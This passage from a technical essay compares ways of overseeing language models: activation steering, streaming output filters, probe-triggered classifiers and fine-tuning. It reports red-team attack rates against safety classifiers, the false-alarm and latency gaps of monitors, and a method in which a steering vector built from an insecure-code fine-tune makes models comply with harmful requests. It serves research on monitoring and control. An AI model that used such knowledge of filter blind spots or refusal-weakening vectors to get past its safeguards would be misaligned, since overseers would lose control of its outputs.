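An obvious improvement would be to steer only when the coming check is unnecessary. Vitenko labelled 43,539 checks by making the 1.7B model answer before and after each one. Only 1.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 41% left a right answer unchanged. In most of the others, the answer was wrong both before and after the check.

A steering vector built only from the redundant checks was almost identical to one built from the useful ones, and using it reduced accuracy about as much as using the original. Vitenko then kept the original direction and trained a probe to determine when to switch it off. At each break, the probe estimated whether a useful check was about to start. Its AUC was 0.84, meaning a break before a useful check scored higher than another break 84% of the time.

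Only about 51 in 10,000 breaks come before a useful check. Vitenko set the probe to pause steering at the highest-scoring 10% of breaks. Those 1,000 breaks would include only about 19 of the 51. Each pause covered the break that triggered it and the next three.

On 400 hard MATH questions, Vitenko compared these pauses with random ones that left the same share of breaks unsteered, about 28%. The probe did not improve accuracy (86.8%, against 87.8% for random pauses), and it reduced the tokens saved from 29.5% to 20.1%. Counts from 200 answers per condition help explain why:

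| Steering | Useful checks per answer | Redundant checks per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 21.1 |
| At every eligible break | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| With random pauses | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| With pauses chosen by the probe | 0.48 | 7.6 |

The probe preserved twice as many useful checks as random pauses did, but even more redundant ones, because a run of doubt could follow once steering stopped. Redundant checks more than doubled even with random pauses. This fits the cache test result that earlier edits do not suppress doubt for long without new ones.

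Even a more accurate probe might not predict whether steering will help, because that depends on the difference between the outcomes with and without the edit. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar problem in deciding when to stop, using the example of two unfinished solutions that each have a 50% chance of ending correctly if the model continues. If the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in one and 25% in the other, stopping helps the first and harms the second, although both have the same forecast. Vitenko's probe predicted whether a useful check was coming, but not whether the model would find the mistake later if steering suppressed that check.

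### Models fine-tuned on steered solutions

Finally, Vitenko asked whether a model could learn the shorter style and keep it without any edits. Qwen3-8B solved several thousand MATH training problems with and without steering. Vitenko then fine-tuned one copy on the shortest correct steered solution to each problem and another on the shortest correct unsteered one. Two further copies learned from pairs of solutions, one preferred and one rejected, through a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). All four then worked without steering:

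| Training data | 1,000 mixed problems: tokens saved / accuracy | 400 hard problems: tokens saved / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest unsteered solutions | 0.2% / −0.52 | 2.1% / −0.88 |
| Shortest steered solutions | 33.2% / −0.85 | 28.7% / −1.44 |
| DPO, unsteered solutions preferred | 8.5% / −0.12 | 7.7% / −0.25 |
| DPO, steered solutions preferred | 9.7% / −0.40 | 9.7% / −0.50 |

Training on the model's own shortest solutions barely shortened its answers, so the model must have learned the shorter style from the steered examples. Steered examples added little with DPO.

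The model trained directly on steered solutions also lost more accuracy than the steered model that wrote them, which lost 0.02 points on the mixed problems and 0.31 on the hard ones. Training may have caused part of this loss, since the copy trained on unsteered solutions also became slightly less accurate. On competition problems, the model trained on steered solutions used 15.7% fewer tokens and lost 4.5 points, so fine-tuning did not prevent the loss of accuracy on hard problems. Vitenko trained each copy only once, so the smaller differences between them are uncertain.

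## Comparison with output filtering

An output filter checks the text itself, which Vitenko's steering method did not do.

### What a filter reads, and when

A filter can read the user's prompt, the output so far or the finished output. The classifiers on Anthropic's Fable models also check search results, files and anything else the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. When a classifier flags something, Anthropic's system can block the request before any output or stop the answer partway. It passes many flagged requests to a less capable model.

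*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) schedules a filter to run after each sentence. For an answer of T tokens, an end-of-text filter runs once and a token-level filter runs T times. In SentGuard, a buffer hides each sentence until it passes the filter, and the model writes the next sentence in the meantime.

Suppose a 1,000-token answer turns towards a bad outcome at token 300, but its first harmful sentence runs from token 400 to token 420. An end-of-text filter would respond 700 tokens after the turn, and a sentence-level filter 120 tokens after it. A token-level filter might respond a few tokens sooner, but most of the delay would remain because no harmful text appears until token 400. An activation edit could act at token 300 if a probe detected the turn then.

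In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) try to shorten this wait with a filter that forecasts harm from the text alone. They completed each partial answer 16 times, using four models, had another model score the completions, and trained the filter to predict the average score. Its largest version flagged 92.6% of 813 unsafe answers by the end of the first unsafe sentence, compared with 89.9% for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, an open filter from Alibaba. Both wrongly flagged about 4.5% of harmless answers chosen to look suspicious. But in 91% of the unsafe answers, the first unsafe sentence was the opening one, so the test gives little evidence about answers that become unsafe deep into a long text.

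### False alarms over many checks

A filter raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold, and frequent checks give it more chances to do so by mistake. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 checks is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

Successive checks read much of the same text, so their errors usually overlap. Their combined error rate is therefore lower than if they were independent, but it can still be high. On Yu and colleagues' test set, the end-of-text version of Qwen3Guard scored 95.3 out of 100 for complete answers on a measure combining missed harm and false alarms. When they ran it after every sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe answers at some point. SentGuard, which they trained on partial answers, caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences across five datasets and flagged 7.4% of safe ones.

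Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, avoid this problem by setting the threshold on whole texts. They count a safe text as one false alarm if any check flags it. For a target rate ε and n safe texts, they choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

(safe texts flagged + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 999 safe texts and a target of 5%, the threshold may flag at most 49 of them. A target of 0.05% requires at least 1,999 safe texts, and with exactly 1,999 the threshold may flag none. The guarantee holds on average, and only if new texts resemble those used to set the threshold.

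A threshold chosen on one set of texts may flag a larger share of safe answers when applied to real texts. In *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026), a threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe answers flagged 8.6% of the safe answers in another dataset.

A filter can also wait for more evidence before it raises an alarm. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, require two flagged tokens in a row, which prevents some false alarms but adds delay. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects this trade-off to the older statistical problem of detecting a change in a stream of data. The delay lets more bad text through a filter, and in a steering loop it can also make the corrections unstable.

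### Detection, delay and computing cost

Zibakhsh and colleagues compared three streaming filters for a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. One was a separate guard model of the same size, and another was a probe on the model's activations. The third, their own ToRA, runs the model's upper layers a second time with small trained changes and shares its attention cache. They replayed 813 unsafe answers through each filter:

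| | Separate guard | Probe | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected, 5% false-alarm limit | 84.7% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| Detected, 1% false-alarm limit | 61.0% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Median delay in tokens, 5% / 1% limit | 7 / 17 | 7 / 12 | 5 / 8 |
| Added time per token | 85.9% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Added memory | about 2,050 MiB | 6 MiB | 9 MiB |

Tightening the false-alarm limit from 5% to 1% lowered each filter's detection rate by 23 or 24 percentage points. But the 5% limit is hard to use in practice when harm is rare. If one answer in 100 is unsafe, the separate guard would raise about 8 correct alarms and 50 false ones per 1,000 answers at the 5% limit, compared with 6 and 10 at the 1% limit.

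The separate guard was slow partly because it was as large as the model it checked. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for a range of filters. That is 24% to 97% of the time an 8B model takes to write a token, but 2% to 10% of the time a 70B model takes.

Reading only part of the text makes a filter slightly less accurate. Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen3Guard's streaming version scores about two points lower on average than its end-of-text version. In about 86% of cases involving ordinary answers, the streaming version's first alarm fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked. Reasoning traces were harder, and it detected unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of them.

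Most of these filters screen for dangerous or abusive content, but someone overseeing a long argument may care more about mistakes. Schirmer and colleagues monitored mathematical solutions with a separate model that scores each step. With a false-alarm target of about 30%, it caught more than 90% of Mistral-7B's wrong solutions. Mistral's own token probabilities, which take no extra computation to obtain, caught only about half. The simple threshold usually raised its alarm about halfway through a wrong solution, early enough to save some work. However, few users would accept false alarms on 30% of correct solutions.

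### Stopping and regenerating

Stopping an answer takes little compute but leaves the reader with an unfinished text. Regeneration can take many attempts. If 20% of outputs pass the filter, the model needs 1/0.2 = 5 attempts on average, or 5,000 tokens for a 1,000-token report. The first five attempts all fail 33% of the time.

The number of attempts a filter needs also depends on where it restarts generation. In the earlier example of a decision point, 7 of 10 completions started before sentence 12 were correct, but only 1 of 10 started after it. Getting a correct answer would take 1.4 attempts on average when restarting before that sentence, compared with 10 when restarting after it. A filter that discards only the latest sentence may therefore keep the one that caused the problem.

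Repeated attempts also give a weak filter more chances to miss a bad answer. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are good, and the filter passes all of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. If the system blocks flagged answers, 8% of requests receive a bad answer. If it regenerates until an answer passes, 29% of requests do (0.08/0.28).

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, tested a system that goes back only a short way:

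1. The system hides the latest 40 tokens in a buffer, and a guard model checks the text every 20 tokens.
2. After an alarm, the system deletes the buffer and restores the attention cache to its earlier state.
3. The model writes a brief criticism of its own answer and continues from there.
4. The guard checks the new text, and the system allows up to five such attempts.

This reduced Qwen2.5-7B's harmful answers from about 12% to 4.5%. Readers waited for 57 tokens on average, including 40 to fill the buffer at the start.

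The experiments also show how much constant intervention can damage answer quality. Hu, Huang and colleagues subtracted the token scores of a deliberately unsafe model from those of the original. When they did this at full strength throughout every answer, 6.6% of answers were still harmful, and the answers almost never beat GPT-4o's in quality comparisons. When they did it only after an alarm, 4.6% of answers were harmful, and the answers won about half of the comparisons.

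Zhao and colleagues used the same procedure with Qwen3Guard as the guard for Qwen3-4B. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of safe answers rose from 48% to 86% without reasoning, and from 44% to 72% with reasoning. More than a quarter of those answers with reasoning were still unsafe, even though the system could intervene repeatedly.

### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm in a filter loses or delays text. If the system deletes the buffer, restores the cache and samples again, the discarded words can't influence the rest. In *CARE*, unnecessary self-criticism stays in the context, where it can influence later text.

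An unnecessary activation edit also persists, and later text builds on it. Users may not notice the edit, whereas they can see when an output filter stops an answer. A steering loop could undo an edit by restoring a saved copy of the earlier cache, but it would first have to detect the mistake.

A filter's false alarms can still make a model much less useful. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting many false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic. It later rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93% to 56% because of its safeguards. A single alarm can also affect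 later requests, because the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back.

### Anthropic's classifiers and their cost

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original system (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a newer version of that design with three successors. Paid testers looked for ways past each system, and an attack counted as serious if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

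| System | Added compute, relative to first row | Serious attacks per million attempts | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The second design reads the answer together with the prompt, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This helped, but it took more compute until Anthropic added a lightweight first stage. The final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*.

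The improvement in refusals is smaller than a comparison with the 2025 figure suggests. The newer version of the old design already refused only 0.073% of requests, and the two intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one. These rates include correct refusals, so the false-alarm rates are lower.

The final system's saving in compute is much clearer than its improvement against serious attacks. Testers found one serious attack in about 198,000 attempts. They would have expected 1.7 at the previous system's rate, so the apparent improvement could be chance.

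### Probes that trigger a filter

The final system reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a linear probe while the model writes, but the system does not edit them. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

In a month of ordinary traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, but the system refused only 0.05%. More than 99% of the probe's alarms led only to an extra check. If each alarm had triggered an edit, the system would have altered about one exchange in 18, almost always unnecessarily. A probe can therefore be useful for triggering a check long before it is accurate enough to control an edit.

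The probe also needs little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a similar probe for a 27B model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Mistakes overlapped less between the probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked well.

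Other developers have adopted similar designs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a probe followed by Gemini Flash made better predictions than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes against misuse of Gemini for cyberattacks. The probe in *PGuard* (2026) can likewise pass flagged content to a larger guard, or its result can be used to stop or steer the model.

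These probes do not necessarily detect a plan. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe so that it could rate the harmless opening of an answer as harmless even if the answer later became dangerous. That makes the probe closer to what Kortukov and colleagues call detection features than to prediction features. A filter could instead use a forecast to trigger an early check, much as Kortukov and colleagues' algorithm uses a forecast to choose sentences.

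### Choosing between a filter and an edit

Editing a planned internal state can act before the model writes harmful text, if the overseer can find that state and change it reliably. An output filter usually has to wait for some text, but it works without information about how the model produced it. For many harms this is a good tradeoff, because a short buffer can keep the text from the reader while the filter checks it.

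A separate filter also gives the overseer a second measurement, which a steering loop needs if its probe is biased. The filter is not fully independent of the model, since it may have been trained on similar data and share some of the model's blind spots.

Filters are also easier to audit. Anthropic could ask outside experts to comment on its written rules before it retrained the biology classifier, and a reviewer can compare any flagged text with those rules. The classifier is still a neural network that may apply the rules badly, but a reviewer would learn much less from a log of steering vectors and strengths about why the text changed.

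A text filter needs no access to the model's weights, so an outside organisation can run one on a closed model. Probes and edits need access to activations, and Kavumba and colleagues point out that probes are tied to a particular model and version. An overseer would have to retrain the probes after a model update.

Harm that appears only in the whole text is difficult for every method to detect. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) notes that harm often depends on a combination of words and their context, which makes it hard to label single tokens. For example, every sentence in a report on a drug could be true while none mentions a serious side effect. A streaming filter cannot flag the omission at paragraph three, because paragraph four might supply the missing fact. A probe at a paragraph break has the same problem unless the model has already planned the rest in enough detail for the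 probe to read. Only a check of the finished report can establish that the side effect is missing. To correct the report, an overseer must then add a passage or regenerate everything from the point where the side effect belonged.

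## Comparison with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can stop the model from making a recurring mistake. A filter leaves the model unchanged, so if it catches a missing side effect in one drug report, it has to catch it again in the next. An activation edit that the overseer switches off after each text has the same limitation. Steering and fine-tuning overlap, however, because the simplest kind of steering amounts to a small weight change.

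### A constant vector as a bias term

The MLP in each layer ends by multiplying by a matrix W, and may then add a fixed vector b, called a bias. If g(m) is the earlier part of the MLP's computation, the layer's output is

h = m + W g(m) + b

Adding the steering vector αv to every token gives

h + αv = m + W g(m) + (b + αv)

A network with the bias b + αv therefore computes exactly the same probabilities as the steered one. If the layer has no bias, αv becomes its bias. In a model with 8 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 numbers, this adds 4,096 parameters, or about one for every two million existing ones.

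*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trains a steering vector as a bias, starting at zero and adding it to every token at a layer's output. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that the position of the bias affects how it learns. If g is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output, a steering vector applied there with strength α receives the gradient αg, while a bias deeper inside the layer receives a gradient transformed by the operations that follow it.

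The equivalence requires the same vector at every token, including those in the prompt. An edit at a planning point has the more general form

h′(i) = h(i) + α(i, h(i)) v(i)

Here the steering strength is zero except at chosen tokens, and both the strength and the direction can depend on what the model has planned. A fixed bias cannot do this. It cannot even remove 30% of an activation's component along some direction, because the size of that edit varies with the activation.

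The effect of steering a layer's output can be hard to reproduce by changing that layer's weights. A layer adds F(x) to its input x. According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), fine-tuning the layer changes only F(x), whereas steering acts on the sum x + F(x). The two methods can therefore express different functions, and training both together worked better than either alone.

A large network could still learn many rules that depend on the text, such as "after a paragraph break, continue without rechecking", but not how to act on information that only the overseer has. If the overseer knows that a particular couplet should end in "mouse", an edit at the line break can supply that fact, whereas fixed weights give the same probabilities for the same text whatever the overseer knows.

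### Training on examples and on the model's own text

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in an example answer. If the examples contain no mistakes, this does not solve exposure bias. Examples can include mistakes and corrections, but someone has to guess which mistakes the model will make.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards:

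advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If a correct answer contains a mistake and its repair, training also reinforces the repair. This can teach the model to recover, but only from mistakes that it makes and sometimes repairs during training.

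In the earlier toy model, a single edit changes the deviation e once. Fine-tuning could reduce the recurring disturbance w, or the share *a* of a deviation that survives each sentence. If fine-tuning taught the language model to recover from deviations, *a* would be lower in every text it generated afterward.

Training on the model's own text has a compounding problem too. For efficiency, researchers usually sample a large batch of answers and update the model several times before sampling again. By the later updates, the model differs from the version that wrote the answers, so it would reach different partial texts. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, show that an exact correction for token t needs the ratio

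R(t) = r(1) × r(2) × … × r(t)

where r(i) is the updated model's probability for token i divided by the sampling model's. If every ratio is 1.001, the product is 2.7 after 1,000 tokens and about 480 million after 20,000. GRPO uses only the current token's ratio, r(t), and so ignores how much more or less likely the preceding text has become.

The full product varies too much to use, and training with it was unstable. Cai and colleagues instead use its geometric mean, R(t)^(1/t), and ignore an update when this mean is too far from 1. The allowed distance shrinks from 0.2 at the first token to less than 0.001 at the end of a long answer. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics and programming, with answers of up to 20,000 tokens, and tested it on four sets of competition problems in each subject. The table gives average accuracy over eight attempts.

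| Training method | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 28.3% |
| GRPO (ratio for each token) | 27.7% | 52.4% |
| GSPO (one ratio per answer) | 35.1% | 53.7% |
| RIPO (ratio for each token, different limits) | 40.5% | 57.2% |
| TAPO (their method) | 41.0% | 58.6% |

In mathematics, training with GRPO and GSPO eventually collapsed, while TAPO kept improving. With no limit on the ratio, TAPO also collapsed, and with GRPO's fixed limit it became unstable on later tokens.

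These results show that small changes at each token matter over a long text, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed correction. In the example above, the geometric mean is 1.001 at every length, so it omits nearly all of the growth that, according to the theory, needs correcting. RIPO also came within half a point in mathematics without using the earlier tokens. The method addresses the gap between two versions of a model during training, but not the further gap that arises when a released model is given unfamiliar prompts.

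### Prompting, training and steering on one test

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the main ways of controlling a model on the task of working a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. It used 500 concepts for each layer tested, with 144 training examples per concept. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall.

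| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA (small trained matrices added to the weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

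Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it changes activations and leaves the original weights unchanged. It did better than LoRA on both models, so the low scores of ordinary steering vectors do not show that activations are the wrong place to intervene. How researchers find the edit seems to matter more than whether it changes weights or activations. Training the edit does not guarantee a high score, since a single vector scored close to zero when it was trained only to make the example answers more likely.

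Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later found that much of the weakness of sparse autoencoders came from poorly labelled features. They matched features to the tags users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored close to the LoRA result from *AxBench*, but still below prompting.

However, the LoRA score came from the original concepts, and the new labels were simpler, which raised the scores for prompting too. Keeping only the best matches shows that some features steer well, but an overseer needs one that works for the specific problem that has arisen. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

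Prompting did best in *AxBench*, which is a reason not to edit activations when an instruction would do. But the answers were at most 128 tokens long, and the task was to add a topic from the start. The benchmark did not test whether any of these methods could correct an argument halfway through.

### Steering during training

Researchers can also combine steering with training. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, derived difference-of-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) and hallucination (stating made-up facts). An overseer can subtract such a vector while the model generates text. In preventative steering, researchers instead add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards.

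Adding a vector for an unwanted trait during training can prevent the model from learning the trait, because the vector supplies what the weights would otherwise learn. Suppose the model starts at a trait level of 0 and fitting the training data requires a level of 3. Ordinary training moves the weights by 3. If a vector already supplies 2, training moves the weights by only 1, and the model is left at 1 when the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 5, training pushes the weights to −2.

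*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz et al., 2026) reports this reversal in Qwen2.5-7B. Training on data full of malicious advice initially pushed the activations towards an "evil" direction, but adding the vector made training push them away from it. After training, the model scored 33 out of 100 for evil, compared with 92 without the vector. Removing the gradient along this direction weakened the protection but did not eliminate it, so the reversal explains only part of the effect.

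Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two uses directly. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. Its accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more. They then chose the strength at which each method brought hallucination back to its original level:

| Method | Accuracy on new facts | General knowledge |
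|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 93% | preserved |
| Steering during generation | 37% | substantially reduced |
| Steering during training | 79% | preserved |

Steering during generation suppressed many of the facts the model had just learned, perhaps because the model does not distinguish new facts from invented ones. Steering during training let the model learn most of the facts while the vector was present, but the model still scored 14 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

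Stronger preventative steering can block harmless learning as well. When Grant and colleagues wrote all the malicious training answers in capital letters, the unsteered model used capitals 99% of the time and the steered model 51%. Higher strengths almost eliminated the evil trait but stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

A general knowledge test can miss other side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models complied with harmful requests after preventative steering. Knowledge scores barely changed, but at the highest strength, the hallucination vector cut compliance on one test from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet hallucination itself stayed at 70% or more in every model. The sycophancy vector slightly raised Llama's compliance on the same test, from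 8% to 12%, and lowered it on another.

Most of these accidental changes were improvements, and fine-tuning on the hallucination data had probably already weakened refusals. Each result comes from a single run. Even so, an overseer could have approved either vector from its knowledge scores without learning that it altered refusals.

### Misalignment from a steering vector

Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" when training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a steering vector can have the same effect without any change to the weights. They built the vectors in three steps:

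1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on 6,000 requests for code with insecure answers.
2. They gave the same requests, without answers, to the original model and the copy, and recorded both sets of activations.
3. They averaged the differences over the tokens of each request and then over all requests, which gave one vector per layer.

They added these vectors to the original model at strength 3 in a few middle layers, only on the prompt and the first three decoding steps. The table shows the share of harmful requests from two tests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, that received a coherent harmful answer.

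| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% / 0% | 19.8% / 28.7% | 23.3% / 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% / 4.3% | 21.7% / 32.7% | 57.5% / 62.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% / 2.7% | 1.9% / 6.7% | 11.2% / 15.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% / 4.3% | 0.6% / 8.0% | 20.4% / 34.0% |

The steered version did worse than the fine-tuned version in all six models tested. Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of request, from malware to financial advice. Answers on the first test could run to 600 tokens, so editing the prompt and the first few steps was enough to affect text long after the edits stopped.

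Steering at strength 3 applies three times the average change that fine-tuning made at those layers, so the two methods are not compared on equal terms. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B that steered different layers, strength 1 produced harmful answers to 0.3% of requests and strength 2.5 to 37%. Strength 5 produced none, because almost every answer was gibberish. The rates also vary between runs. Another run with the main test's layers and strength gave 33.6% on StrongREJECT instead of 23.3%, so the small gap between steering and fine-tuning in this model is little evidence of a real difference.

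Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, which is narrower than the spontaneous bad behaviour that the term usually covers. The effect depends on what the vector contains, since vectors from a copy fine-tuned on secure code produced no harmful answers, and nearly all the steered text was coherent. That copy itself gave harmful answers to 10% and 15% of requests in the two tests, so even harmless fine-tuning had weakened its refusals.

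### When to train a correction in

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, recommend updating the weights when a change should be global and lasting, and steering when it should be temporary or depend on the context. They base this on a qualitative reading of earlier work, which they call indicative. Their recommendation fits the measurements here, with some qualifications.

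Steering is easier to reverse than fine-tuning between texts, or for one user at a time. Ostermann and colleagues count reversibility as a strength of steering and a weakness of full fine-tuning, but an overseer can also undo full fine-tuning by restoring the old weights, if they were kept, and can undo LoRA fine-tuning by detaching the adapter. Neither method repairs a text it has already damaged, since switching off a steering edit does not remove the words and cache entries it has already produced.

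Whether fine-tuning or steering takes less computing depends on how often the correction is needed. If training takes as much computing as writing 10,000 reports, and measuring and editing planned states adds 20% to the computing for each report, fine-tuning takes less in total after 50,000 reports. Steering with a constant vector adds almost no computing, so computing alone is no reason to replace it with fine-tuning.

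A correction made by fine-tuning also affects texts that didn't need it. Suppose it repairs every faulty text but damages 1% of the others. If 20 out of 1,000 texts are faulty, it repairs 20 and damages about 10. If 500 are faulty, it repairs 500 and damages 5. Rare faults are therefore better candidates for temporary edits, provided the overseer can detect them without too many false alarms.

Neither method reliably covers situations that nobody foresaw. Fine-tuning may generalise beyond its examples, but it can generalise badly, as it did when models were trained on insecure code. With steering, an overseer can respond to a new problem during generation, but needs a direction that works in that situation. Pinto (2026) points out in *Present but Rescaled* that researchers calibrate steering almost entirely in single-turn chat, while models increasingly work as agents that use tools. A steering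 strength chosen in chat may be wrong for agents.

Fine-tuning has a more persistent effect than a single edit, because the new weights act at every token, whereas the edit may fade after a few sentences. A fine-tuned model is also easier to test, because it stays the same for every later text. With feedback steering, the overseer has to test the model, the probe and the editing rule together, over many possible sequences of edits. Testing the weights alone is not enough if someone can add a vector later, so Cao and colleagues recommend testing steering interventions as deployed.

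Fine-tuning suits a correction if most texts of some kind need it, its content is the same each time, and the overseer can collect checked examples, preferably including recoveries from the model's own mistakes. For example, a model could be fine-tuned to always list a drug's serious side effects. A new instruction or a temporary edit to the model's internal state makes more sense for changing the conclusion of one report because of a fact that arrived that morning.

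An overseer who is unsure can start with the edit. If the edit is needed repeatedly, the overseer can use the corrected texts as training data, but only after someone has checked them for errors. After training on Vitenko's steered solutions, Qwen3-8B wrote shorter solutions but was less accurate on competition problems.
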